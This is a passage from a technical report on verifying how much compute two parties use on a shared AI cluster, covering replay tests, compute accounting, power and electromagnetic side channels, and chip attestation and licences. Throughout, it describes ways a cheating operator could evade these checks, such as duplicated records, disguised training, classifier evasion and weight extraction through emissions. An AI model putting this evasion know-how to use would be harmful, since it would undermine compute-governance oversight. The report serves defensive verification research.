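The third model, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, was harder to check. The standard version of the test could reliably detect the slight increase in randomness within a few thousand tokens when prover and verifier used the same setup, but not when the honest runs came from a mix of A100 and H200 chips. Karvonen and colleagues also left one honest software package out of the main analysis for this model because its deviations were about as large as those from the 8-bit store. The parties therefore have to decide in advance which differences they will accept as honest.

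A second method, Activation-DiFR, sends a compressed summary of the activations instead. It detected 4-bit compression of the model from two tokens and needed 25 to 75 per cent less data than earlier methods of this kind. Like TOPLOC, it cannot show which model wrote the text, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both of their methods where the stakes are high. They did not test either on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a model by using a smaller one to draft its tokens.

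More sensitive tests may be possible. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* compares the scores a model gives to every possible next token. Honest reruns differed by at most about 11 on the measure used, while a single step of fine-tuning changed the scores by at least 471. However, only the batch size varied between the honest reruns, and a change of chip might have added more noise.

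### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is false and the verifier checks k records at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.1 per cent and k = 3,200, this comes to 96 per cent. The total number of records hardly matters, so 3,200 checks work about as well for a billion records as for a million. If each record held 1,024 tokens, rerunning the 3,200 on B's 100-billion-parameter model would take under half an hour of one chip's time at 40 per cent utilisation.

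The formula assumes that every check is correct. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 3,200 checks of accurate records would raise about 32 alarms, while a sample of the same size with p = 0.1 per cent would contain only about three false records. A single alarm is therefore weak evidence. The verifier can rerun the flagged records on matching chips or set a stricter threshold for raising an alarm, which loses little sensitivity if the verifier is looking for an entirely different model.

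Clymer raises the related worry that, because current replay prototypes accept about 1 per cent error, a developer could produce 1 per cent of its output with an undeclared model and pass off the mismatches as noise. A commenter replied that the 1 per cent applies to the tokens within each reply, and that a reply from another model would contain far more mismatches, so checking each reply separately would expose it. The experiments on DiFR support this answer for large changes, which show up within a few hundred tokens. For changes that take 5,000 tokens to detect, the verifier has to pool many replies and could miss a few forged ones among them. Clymer thinks the share of output that a developer could pass off as noise would have to fall below 0.01 per cent before replay would seriously slow secret training. He later added that he thought replay was probably workable.

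The formula also counts records rather than operations. Suppose B divides its 2.6 × 10^23 operations into a million records and puts a tenth of the operations into 100 very large false records. Then p is only 0.01 per cent, and 3,200 checks have a 27 per cent chance of finding a false record. A large hidden run that fills few records is therefore hard to find by sampling records at random. The verifier can instead pick tokens at random, which makes longer records more likely to be checked. Each pick would then have a 10 per cent chance of landing in a false record, and 50 picks would have a more than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one. This requires B to split its large jobs into segments that the verifier can rerun separately.

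### Adding up the declared work

Replay cannot find work that B never declared, so the verifier also uses compute accounting, which compares the total computation in the declarations confirmed by replay with the cluster's capacity. If these declarations from A and B account for 97 per cent of capacity, the other 3 per cent is 7.8 × 10^22 operations, or 30 per cent of B's allotment. Clymer suggests that accounting for more than 95 per cent of a developer's computation would make secret training impractical with current methods. On this cluster, however, 5 per cent of capacity is half of B's allotment. The accounting has to be more complete when the limited party has a smaller share of the cluster.

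Baker and colleagues convert declared operations into chip-hours by dividing them by the product of the chip's peak operations per hour and its utilisation, the fraction of that peak it achieves. Each chip in the example has a peak of 3.6 × 10^18 operations per hour, so B's full allowance accounts for about 180,000 chip-hours at 40 per cent utilisation and about 144,000 at 50 per cent. The difference of 36,000 chip-hours is 5 per cent of the cluster's total for the month. B could use those hours for covert compute if the verifier assumes 40 per cent and B actually achieves 50, while the same number of honest chip-hours would look suspicious if the verifier assumes 50 per cent and B achieves 40.

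Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the kind of work. They propose that the verifier assume the best rate achievable in practice for each kind of work, and help an honest prover reach it. They also describe two alternatives based on physical measurements. The verifier could estimate the number of operations from power use, or check that each chip's electrical pattern fits its declared job, as Kimpson (2026) does in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Power readings would give the verifier a total that does not depend on B's word. However, Kimpson and colleagues calculate that replay adds almost nothing to a power meter and declarations without on-site sensors.

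Like mathematical proofs, replay shows that the work is correct, but not where it ran. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a recorder on a cluster's network cables, which could link the records to the shared machines.

### Inflated declarations, idle chips and other work

A party under a compute cap may have a reason to understate its work, but accounting also gives it a reason to overstate, because declaring work it never performed leaves room for covert compute. Overstating gains B nothing under a plain compute cap, since the invented operations count against its allowance. But B is also allowed to run only the named model, and it could run a forbidden one in place of the invented operations without leaving a gap in the accounts.

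The simplest way to inflate a declaration is to do a job once and report it several times. Each copy passes replay because the work is genuine, and random sampling is unlikely to reveal the repetition. If B declared 1.3 billion records and each appeared twice, the chance that a random sample of 3,200 would include both copies of any record is about 0.4 per cent. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend searching the records for exact and near duplicates and requiring them to be rare. An honest operator has little need for duplicates because it can store and reuse answers.

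B could also declare a program padded with calculations that don't affect the result, then skip them when running it. Baker and colleagues would look for such padding with a compiler and an AI model that reads code, and would check whether a trained model is as good as its declared computing should have made it. They consider padding the hardest form of inflation to counter, but it is less of a problem for A and B, who can name the exact program in their agreement. B might also declare requests whose answers it can predict without running the model. Baker and colleagues would then require both the activations and the answers to match.

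Replay cannot verify that a chip was idle, because idle time leaves no output to rerun. Baker and colleagues suggest counting active chip-hours with an electricity meter on each server's supply, with seals and cameras to guard against tampering. Another approach is to fill a chip's memory with random data and later check that the chip can return it. A chip that had deleted the data to make room for a model would fail the check. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of researchers in this field, mentions a proposal by Baker that builds on such memory checks. If neither method is available, the agreement could count every hour as used unless B can show that it was idle.

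A might use part of its nine-tenths for work that doesn't involve AI, such as weather simulations, and the verifier must account for that too. Baker and colleagues propose that A save the state of the simulation at intervals, so that the verifier can rerun the stretch between two saved states. A could also move such work to ordinary processors. If neither is practical, the verifier could examine the program or its pattern of data movement to confirm that the work isn't AI, but would still need to establish how much of it there was.

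### Training runs

Replay tests for training are older than these tests for inference. In proof-of-learning, which Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021, the trainer saves copies of the model at regular intervals, along with the data used between them. A verifier picks two consecutive copies, repeats the training from the first and checks that the result is close to the second.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) turned this into a plan for monitoring large training runs. Built-in software on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The trainer would keep a transcript of the run, including its data, settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that retraining from the transcript produced the snapshots they found. The plan also required governments to track chips through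 the supply chain, so that nobody could build up an uncounted stock. Shavit presented the plan as a set of open problems rather than a finished design, and noted that many chips already sold lacked the necessary security features.

Proof-of-learning has a gap similar to the problem of few records. A trainer could join the records of two separate runs and present them as one, and every segment would be genuine except the one at the join. If the run had 10,000 segments and the verifier reran 300, it would have a 3 per cent chance of picking that segment. The better defence is to test every segment in a way that takes little compute, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

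Baker and colleagues therefore combine partial replay with further constraints, many of them from a 2023 paper by Choi and colleagues. The trainer must use initial weights and a data order that are verifiably random, so that it can't arrange the data to produce a model it already has. The verifier also checks that each saved copy has memorised the data it saw most recently, as models normally do. Choi and colleagues tested some of these defences, but nobody has shown that they rule out every false transcript. A random data order is also impossible in the kinds of reinforcement learning where the model produces its own data during training.

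The rounding problem is worse in training, because each step builds on the last. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses it by controlling the differences between the trainer's hardware and an outside auditor's. In a discussion of *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, one participant suggested starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. For A and B, the cautious choice would be to forbid training on B's share at first. B's declared work would then consist only of requests to a known model, which the verifier can already replay.

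### The Amodo pilot

The hardware company Amodo is building a pilot replay system on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. According to its summer 2026 article, *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the system combines DiFR with devices that record network traffic. The article gives no detection or false-alarm rates. The published rates for TOPLOC and DiFR come mainly from experiments in which the same researchers ran both the honest and the dishonest setups, so they provide little evidence of how the methods would perform against a determined opponent who controls the building. The start-up Lucid Computing is addressing this gap more directly with a test site for verification methods on H100 servers. A government-funded team of attackers decides what to test there and publishes the results, including the failures.

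## Experiments on measuring compute from outside the chip

Accelerators have built-in sensors for power, temperature and activity, but the software of the prover, B, reads them. B could therefore report an invented reading, or replay one recorded during a permitted job. The verifier can instead clamp its own external meter around the power cable, so that the readings don't pass through any chip or program that B controls. Kimpson and colleagues add that verifiers could fit such meters to existing data centres, whereas tamper-resistant built-in sensors do not yet exist.

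Power is the obvious quantity to measure because every operation uses energy. If every operation used the same amount, the verifier could divide the total energy by that amount to get the number of operations.

### One power reading, many amounts of work

Kimpson and colleagues describe a chip's power draw with a simple equation:

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The overhead is the power the chip draws whether or not it computes anything. Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 60 are overhead. At 2 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, the other 240 watts support 120 trillion operations per second. At 1 picojoule, they support 240 trillion, but the meter shows 300 watts in both cases.

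Energy per operation varies a lot. Kimpson and colleagues measured the time and energy an Nvidia A100 took to run the same matrix multiplication in 60 combinations of number format, data and memory use. The number format with the highest energy use per operation used 13.5 times as much as the one with the lowest. Changing the data made a difference of nearly a factor of two, because circuits use energy when bits flip between 0 and 1, and multiplying zeros flips very few. Where the data sat in memory changed the figure by only 4 per cent, though it would probably matter more for work that moves more data. Voltage also matters, but it changes with the chip's clock speed, which the researchers could not control, so they assumed a factor of about 1.5. The prover chooses all of these, and their effects cannot be separated in the power reading.

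### The energy budget and beta

The verifier starts from the number of operations B declared and asks how much energy honest work could have used. It has to allow for the most expensive plausible version of that work, with the highest plausible overhead, and can raise an alarm only above that total. If the declared work was in fact cheap and the overhead low, the difference is energy that B could spend on covert compute without causing an alarm. This gives the energy budget:

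hidden operations ≤ (D × C + O) / c

Here C is the number of declared operations, D is the gap between the highest and lowest plausible energy per declared operation, O is the gap between the highest and lowest overhead energy, and c is the least energy a hidden operation can use.

Hidden work also has to fit on the machine. If the machine could perform at most M operations in the period in the declared format, the C operations of declared work take up at least a share h = C/M of the period, leaving at most 1 − h for hidden work. If the hidden work uses a format that runs g times as fast, its capacity limit is (1 − h) × g, in units of M.

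Kimpson and colleagues define beta as the largest hidden computation that the power trace cannot exclude, as a share of the machine's declared capacity M. They calculate an upper bound on it, which is the smaller of the two limits:

β = min [ h × D/c + O/(c × M), (1 − h) × g ]

For declared 16-bit work on the A100, the energy per operation ranged from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, so D is 1.09. The hidden operations that used the least energy were on 8-bit integers, at 0.51 picojoules each, and D divided by 0.51 is 2.14. The overhead was uncertain by 41 watts, enough to power hidden work equal to 26 per cent of M. At h = 0.42, the energy limit allows hidden work of 0.42 × 2.14 + 0.26, or 1.16 times M, and the capacity limit allows the same amount, 0.58 × 2. This is the worst case, because less declared work would hide less energy use and more would leave less spare capacity. If declared work fills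 the machine completely, beta is zero.

A beta of 1.16 means that B could conceivably hide more operations than the machine's declared capacity. This figure may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that one run can reach the published peak speeds and the most favourable value of every other quantity at once. At the speeds the researchers' own programs reached, beta falls to 0.91. The researchers also tested how much a real cheat could hide by comparing honest runs with runs that used the same energy but included undeclared work. The largest hidden load that passed the alarm test was 0.41 of capacity, so the true worst case for this chip lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

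### What lowers the bound

Even for the figure of 1.16, the verifier needs a meter and must confirm that the declared work ran and used the declared number format. Further checks and assumptions lower the bound, and each row below includes those in the rows above it.

| What the verifier has | Beta | Multiple of B's 10% share |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted meter, and confirmation of the declared work and its number format | 1.16 | 11.6 |
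| Re-execution of the declared work, with the original clock speed and memory use known | 0.34 | 3.4 |
| Grounds to assume that hidden work costs at least as much energy as two measured AI workloads | 0.071 | 0.71 |
| Grounds to assume that the chip was never cold | 0.059 | 0.59 |

Re-execution helps because the verifier can measure the energy the declared work uses instead of allowing for a wide range. But that energy depends on voltage, so the verifier has to know the clock speed at which B ran the work, and Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to determine it. Without the clock speed, beta stays at about 1. The figure of 0.34 also assumes that the verifier's chips and B's use nearly the same energy. Measurements on three more A100s agreed to within 2 to 3 per cent. The researchers estimate that beta would be about 0.54 if the chips came from different manufacturers.

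The last two rows rest on assumptions about B's behaviour. The 0.51-picojoule operations multiplied zeros, which accomplishes nothing, so Kimpson and colleagues also measured part of a real language model processing real text. It needed at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, so the same spare energy allows only a fifth as much hidden work. Using this figure is reasonable if the verifier fears a hidden language model, but nobody has shown that all useful work needs that much energy. The final row assumes that the chip is busy throughout, with its data in memory, so its overhead cannot be as low as a cold chip's.

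Suppose the 1,000 shared chips behaved like one A100. The hidden work in the test, 0.41 of capacity, would be 4.1 times B's allotment. Even in the best case, 59 per cent of an allotment would be unexplained. If A and B declared work equal to 91 per cent of the cluster's peak, the capacity limit alone would cap hidden work at about 1.8 allotments. But at the more ordinary utilisation of 40 per cent, the cluster is close to the worst case even if every chip is busy all month, because the verifier cannot rule out that the declared work ran at peak speed and left most of the month free.

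The real figures for a cluster could be worse. Kimpson and colleagues measured energy with the chip's own counter, which they could trust in their laboratory. A meter on the power feed would also measure the energy used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which adds uncertainty. Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the formula to a whole facility, where the prover can choose how to spread declared work over many chips.

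### Telling training from inference

Power readings may be more useful for finding out what kind of work B did, which matters if the agreement forbids training on B's share. Each training step ends with a weight update, which mostly moves data, so the chip's power draw briefly drops and fluctuates in a different pattern.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. These covered training and inference with 17 open models, and 25 kinds of non-AI activity, including an idle chip. Their classifier identified recordings as training, inference or non-AI activity with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data.

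Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. For each one, they trained the classifier on the other three and tested it on the fourth. It detected three of the disguises at least 99 per cent of the time. The hardest disguise hid short updates to a small part of the model among long stretches of ordinary inference, and the classifier detected it between 48 and 88 per cent of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power raised this to at least 98 per cent. They designed the rule for this disguise, so the higher figure is weaker evidence of how well the method would detect a new one. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent on the four models for which the paper reports the slowdown.

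The inference in this experiment consisted only of reading prompts. B's permitted work would look different because it includes writing replies one token at a time, which loads the chip differently. Every training recording also contained at least one complete update, but a single update in a large training run can take longer than five seconds.

The largest set of tests uses the chip's own counters. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took nine readings once a second, including power, temperature, memory use and traffic to the host computer. Over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, their classifier distinguished training from everything else with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It made no errors on new runs of undisguised work when it had data from the same type of chip.

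To test disguised work, the researchers alternated between inventing new disguises and retraining the classifier, covering 20 families of disguise over five rounds. The classifier detected every disguise it had trained on. It averaged 92 per cent on unfamiliar ones, but this fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the evader had studied how the classifier worked internally. A verifier would therefore have good reason to keep its classifier secret.

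Rahman and Tajdari report wrongly flagging about 3 per cent of non-training work as training. At that rate, checking an honest chip every 30 seconds would produce about 2,600 false alarms in thirty days. The verifier would have to look for runs of alarms, and a cheat could respond by training in short bursts to avoid detection.

These results also depend on nobody having tampered with the counters. Rahman and Tajdari compared the counters' readings with those from a cheap smart plug that measured the power drawn by a whole desktop computer. During undisguised AI and scientific work, the computer drew 68 to 80 watts more than the graphics chip reported. Some disguises raised this difference to between 180 and 230 watts because they kept the main processor busy, which the graphics chip's counters did not show. An outside meter can therefore reveal some disguises as well as protect against forged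 readings.

More detailed counters can distinguish between kinds of inference, which would help A check that B runs only the named model. According to Rahman and Tajdari, a system called WAVE identified inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy, but collecting its data made the workloads take 13 to 54 times as long. With that slowdown, a verifier could use WAVE only for occasional checks.

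Evidence is mixed on whether network traffic reveals training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that traffic between chips in the same server is a good sign of training, because large models also need such traffic for inference. It gives even less weight to the number of chips a job uses, since an operator can split one job into several that look harmless. Rahman and Tajdari nevertheless detected disguised training on several chips at least 99.6 per cent of the time, and attribute this to the distinctive traffic between the chips. Their nine counters do not measure this traffic directly, so the classifier must have detected its side effects. Their tests used at most eight chips in one server.

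### Challenge-response timing tests

A verifier can also give the chip a task at an unpredictable moment and use the verifier's own clock to time the answer. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), Monfared, Ganji and colleagues designed such tests for verifiers that trust neither the computer nor the chip.

One test fills an idle chip's memory with random data and times how long the chip takes to prove the data is still there. The data took up 60 gigabytes of an H100, which typically has 80. The verifier sends a new random number, and the chip must return a hash computed from that number and data from across the 60 gigabytes. If the data had been moved to the host computer's memory to make room for something else, the answer arrived more than 350 milliseconds later, an easily measured delay. A 72-billion-parameter model pushed some of the data out and caused a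 visible delay. Smaller models had less effect, so a small covert model might fit in the remaining memory.

The test uses almost no extra power and barely slows other work, but it takes up memory that legitimate work may need, so it suits idle chips best.

The other tests measure how long a chip takes to solve computing puzzles. When a chip was also running a language model, it solved them more slowly, and larger models slowed it more. Puzzles based on matrix multiplication use the same circuits as AI models, so a delay in solving them is a better sign of AI work than a delay in solving a general puzzle. Each puzzle checks the chip only while the chip is solving it, so the verifier has to keep sending puzzles, which uses more power and slows down legitimate work.

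Monfared and colleagues did not set thresholds or measure how often their tests would raise false alarms or miss covert work. They also propose using a chip's characteristic rounding errors to identify what model of chip it is, but this would not distinguish one H100 from another. B could use an identical chip elsewhere to produce the response expected from the one in the shared cluster, unless the verifier had other evidence of which machine produced it.

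### Heat, sound and electromagnetic emissions

Heat and sound give coarser information. *Machine Learning Based Framework for Estimation of Data Center Power* (2020) uses noise recorded in a university server room to sort power use into four levels. This might reveal that a supposedly idle room was busy, but four levels are too few to check a 10 per cent share.

Heat is more relevant to finding hidden sites. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) cites satellite images in which warm water from a 5,900-megawatt Korean nuclear plant could be traced for up to 100 kilometres. Underwater data centres would give a weaker signal because they would release their heat at depth, whereas the plant released its heat at one point on the surface. Spreading the data centres out would weaken the signal further. Satellites that measure sea temperature accurately have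 coarse resolution, and a newer commercial satellite with 3.5-metre resolution lacks the infrared bands needed to measure absolute temperatures.

Electromagnetic emissions carry much more detail. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues worked out a neural network's structure from the magnetic signal of a graphics chip's power cable. In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, Xiao, Feng and colleagues recovered a network's structure from several metres away.

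In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of the weights themselves. They placed an antenna near an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card, while it ran a language model with one billion parameters. The signals depended on the model's inputs and weights, and some leakage remained at 100 centimetres through glass. Detecting the effect of a single weight took 300,000 recordings. They recovered actual weights reliably from a much smaller chip by holding a probe against it, extracting all 288 weights in one layer of a tiny network. Copying a model with 100 billion parameters this way would be far harder.

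Kimpson and colleagues hope that an antenna could supply the missing clock speed and so make re-execution useful. But in experiments by Horvath and colleagues, a card still emitted a signal at its standard frequency of 2,565 megahertz when a heavier load had pushed the clock to 2,865 megahertz. This suggests that a verifier who finds a signal at the standard frequency cannot conclude that the chip is running at that speed.

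Sensors this sensitive also create a risk for both parties. If A supplied the model in sealed form, B could use an antenna in its own building to study it, while A's sensors might pick up B's data. The parties could limit the detail that a verifier's sensor records. Gargiulo and Kulp found that nearly all the useful signal in their power recordings lay below 20 kilohertz, and their classifier was still about 95 per cent accurate after they cut the sampling rate by a factor of 256. A sensor with a low sampling rate may therefore be enough to detect training while exposing less about the model and its data.

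## Designs and laboratory tests of limits built into chips

With an outside meter, A can only guess at B's clock speed and number format. Circuits inside the chip could record both exactly, but A would have to trust a record that B could alter. The chip industry's partial solution is remote attestation, in which the chip signs a report on its own software.

### Remote attestation step by step

*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the process for two generations of Nvidia accelerator, Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200) and its successor, Blackwell. The process works roughly as follows.

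1. At the factory, Nvidia fuses a secret key into each chip and issues certificates that let others recognise signatures from that chip.
2. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware (its lowest-level software) that Nvidia has signed. It also records hashes of the software, which engineers call measurements.
3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that B cannot answer with an old report.
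4. The chip returns a signed report containing that number and the measurements.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the number, confirms that Nvidia has not revoked the certificates, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes.

NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists 31 items that the latest version of this check produces for each chip. They include the hardware model, an identifier for the individual chip, whether the driver and firmware match the reference values, and whether debugging features are off. None gives the number of operations the chip has performed or the AI model it has loaded.

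To learn about the model, A needs a second report, from the server's main processor. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that the user's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts. The processor signs a measurement of the software the virtual machine started with. A and B could therefore agree on a virtual machine that loads only weights with the named model's fingerprint and keeps a signed count of tokens. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) reports that Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are building similar records for training. In EQTY Lab's version, hardware keys sign the starting software, and a temporary key signs any code and data the user loads later.

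If both reports pass, A knows that one particular chip is genuine and is running the agreed software. A learns nothing about the other 999 chips or about a server in the next building. The reports also don't show whether someone has physically tampered with the hardware, or what the agreed model can do in B's hands. They apply only to a single moment, and B could restart the chip an hour later and run something else, because attestation records which software is running but doesn't force B to use it.

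A can close the gap in time by keeping an encrypted session open. Nertney and Mandakolathur note that resetting the chip destroys the session's keys, so an unbroken session is evidence that nobody has reset the chip.

On the shared cluster, this may be more useful for A's chips than for B's. Suppose A runs its share, 900 of the 1,000 chips, inside its own confidential virtual machines, each with exclusive use of its accelerators, and regularly challenges every chip. B cannot use any of those chips without ending A's session. B is left with 100 chips, which can perform at most 2.6 × 10^23 operations in thirty days at the agreed number format. A would thus limit B's use of the cluster without seeing any of B's records. The limit holds only if B, who controls the building, cannot defeat the isolation and A keeps its sessions open even on chips it isn't using.

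### What current accelerators support

Hopper chips support confidential computing on a single accelerator or on eight assigned to one virtual machine. In the eight-chip mode, data travels unencrypted over NVLink, the fast connection between the chips. Blackwell encrypts that connection too, but support came in stages. In August 2025, the release notes from NVIDIA (2025) still listed confidential computing only on single Blackwell chips.

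Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, tested a server with eight B300 chips, a later Blackwell model. They ran two confidential users side by side, each with two chips, and each user saw only its own chips. They also started a four-chip group but did not run computations on it, and a software bug prevented a full test with all eight.

Nvidia's next system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, puts 72 accelerators and 36 main processors in a rack, so a thousand accelerators would need 14 racks. Nvidia says the chips are in full production. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the system extends confidential computing to the whole rack. The programme of the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) lists an Nvidia talk on the challenge of attesting dozens of accelerators, processors and switches as one system.

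The protection slows some of B's work. Yin and Wang found that matrix multiplication ran at 99.8 per cent of its normal speed, but that language model serving lost 13 to 27 per cent of its throughput. The loss occurs because data moving between the main processor and the accelerator has to pass through a slow encrypted channel. Changing one setting recovered 57 per cent of the loss in one of their tests. Most of the B300 figures come from single runs, so the exact percentages are uncertain. If B's share is counted in chip-hours under the agreement, B would get less work out of it and might ask for a larger one.

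### Counting operations

The H100 already has counters for operations, instructions and data traffic. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) considers adapting these counters the cheapest way to meter a chip, but also the weakest against someone determined to cheat, because they were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware.

Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia turns off the performance counters in its full confidential computing mode because anyone reading them might infer what the chip is doing. The counters work only in a special mode for developers. With Nvidia's standard settings, A and B have to choose between sealing B's work and counting it this way. Firmware that kept the counters private and signed only a monthly total would avoid this conflict, but Nvidia's attestation results have no field for such a total.

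A signed counter would directly bound the quantity that B's cap limits. The verifier would add up the totals from all the chips B can use and compare the sum with 2.6 × 10^23. Attestation could confirm that the agreed counting firmware was running.

Counting the operations behind one particular model is harder, because chips pass results back and forth. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept only a running total, the first would add the second's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. Petrie and Aarne solve this by having each chip keep a separate entry for every chip whose work has contributed to its data. When data arrives, the receiving chip compares each entry with the incoming value and keeps the higher one. A log covering a million chips would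 take up only about 30 megabytes.

A trainer could still hide earlier work by exporting a half-trained model and bringing it back labelled as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest that auditors inspect incoming data, or that the system delay large files. They calculate that with a three-month delay and a limit of 10^26 operations per run, reaching 10^27 in successive runs would take at least 30 months.

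### Licences that run out

A counter shows A that B has gone over the limit, and a licence can stop B from doing so. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a finite budget of operations. When the budget runs out, the chip stops or slows severely until somebody outside renews the budget. B would not need an internet connection, because people could deliver the renewals by hand.

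If B used 250 chips at 40 per cent utilisation, each chip's weekly licence would cover about 2.4 × 10^20 operations. A licence could instead count clock cycles, which are easier to count than operations. But it would then limit chip-hours, and B could do more work per hour by switching to 8-bit numbers. Petrie and Aarne note that a cheat could leave a chip idle to save its cycles for later. A licence therefore needs an expiry date, which requires a clock that B cannot set.

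Whoever signs the licences can shut B down. Petrie and Aarne describe rules under which a chip accepts an instruction only if a set number of parties have signed it. If A, B and an outsider each held a key and any two could renew a licence, neither A nor B alone could block the other.

A single switch would be an obvious target for tampering. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip. Each block would check the licence separately and control circuitry that the chip needs. A block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or under 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects that blocks protected against physical attacks would need more than 40,000 each.

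Ansari also describes a design from the research organisation RAND in which an unlicensed chip falls to 1 per cent of its normal performance. A cluster of 1,000 such chips could still perform 2.6 × 10^22 operations a month, a tenth of B's allotment.

Anyone can read the amount on a signed licence, and attestation could show that the chip runs firmware that enforces it. Installing such firmware on existing accelerators would require the manufacturer's help, because the chips run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed.

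### Restricting links and dividing the hardware

Another proposal that Ansari reviews would let chips exchange data at full speed only within an authorised group, and at less than 1 gigabyte per second outside it, compared with up to 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink on an H100. This would limit the size of the job that chips can do together, but not their total work. The named model's 100 billion parameters take up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so they fit in the combined memory of eight H100s. B could therefore go far over its allotment by serving the model from separate eight-chip groups.

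A link limit would be more useful if the agreement banned training, but even then it is becoming less secure. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on machines on different continents, connected at ordinary internet speeds.

A verifier can check a link limit if the links are encrypted and each chip has keys only for its approved partners. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's capacity. Yin and Wang found that a user of the B300 server can attest its own chips and see whether their links are working, but cannot check the routing tables that determine where data may go or the program that configures the switch between the chips. On the shared cluster, B would run that program.

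NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers a newer NVLink switch and several network cards, which can now attest their own hardware and firmware. The attestation reports would also have to cover the routing settings to close the gap fully.

The same switch can divide a server among several users. A B300 server allows groups of one, two, four or eight chips. If the shared cluster had 125 of these servers, B's share would be twelve whole servers and half of a thirteenth. Partitioning limits how many chips B can use, and therefore its chip-hours and peak rate, without anyone counting operations. Each user can attest the chips in its own group, but the division itself depends on the configuration program, which no user can attest.

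Many Nvidia accelerators can also be split into up to seven isolated parts, which would suit a limited party with a very small share. However, all the confidential modes that Nertney and Mandakolathur describe assign whole chips to one virtual machine. B's tenth is exactly 100 chips, so A and B have no reason to split any.

### Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees

Each of these mechanisms relies on the accelerator or its firmware behaving as its maker promises. Petrie and colleagues propose to reduce that reliance with Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs, which move the checking to a separate device.

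The first component is the guarantee processor, a small computer that observes the accelerator's work and tests it against agreed rules. It could sign a statement that B had trained a model with fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number or anything else about the model. Because the processor is simpler than an accelerator, its makers could publish the whole design for others to inspect. It would repeat a random sample of the declared calculations to check that the accelerator had performed them. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, enough to recheck the work of one of the chip's 192 main processing units.

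The second component is a secure enclosure around both chips. If the parties want only to verify past use, an enclosure that shows tampering is enough. To enforce a limit on future use, the enclosure has to react before an intruder can disable the guarantee processor. One design runs a fine electrical mesh through the walls. Breaking the mesh would erase secret keys and could also destroy the accelerator.

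Cooling complicates this, because an accelerator can give off 1,200 watts of heat and the air or liquid that cools it has to pass through the barrier. One large enclosure around many chips is easier to build than many small ones, but it is more likely to contain a chip that fails, and opening it for repairs would give B a chance to tamper. Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best existing enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

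In the version they favour, the guarantee processor also acts as an interlock through which all data entering or leaving the accelerator must pass, so it can monitor or block the traffic without relying on the accelerator to report it. The closer it sits to the accelerator, the more data it has to handle. An H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes per second with its memory but only 128 with the broader network.

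Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest starting with the network card, which other companies can redesign and replace. But a card at the edge of a server can monitor little of a job that stays inside the server, and B's named model fits in a single server. The card would also have to read the accelerators' memory, which Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks other companies' devices from doing.

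The network card would be a retrofit. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a project costing $10 million to $100 million could put retrofitted or firmware-based versions into use within two to four years if they proved easy to integrate. Building the guarantee processor into new accelerators would make it harder to bypass. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would stay useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. A worldwide agreement would have to wait for both periods to pass. A and B could replace their thousand chips when the first suitable model came out, so they would wait only the one to four years.

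### How ready the mechanisms are

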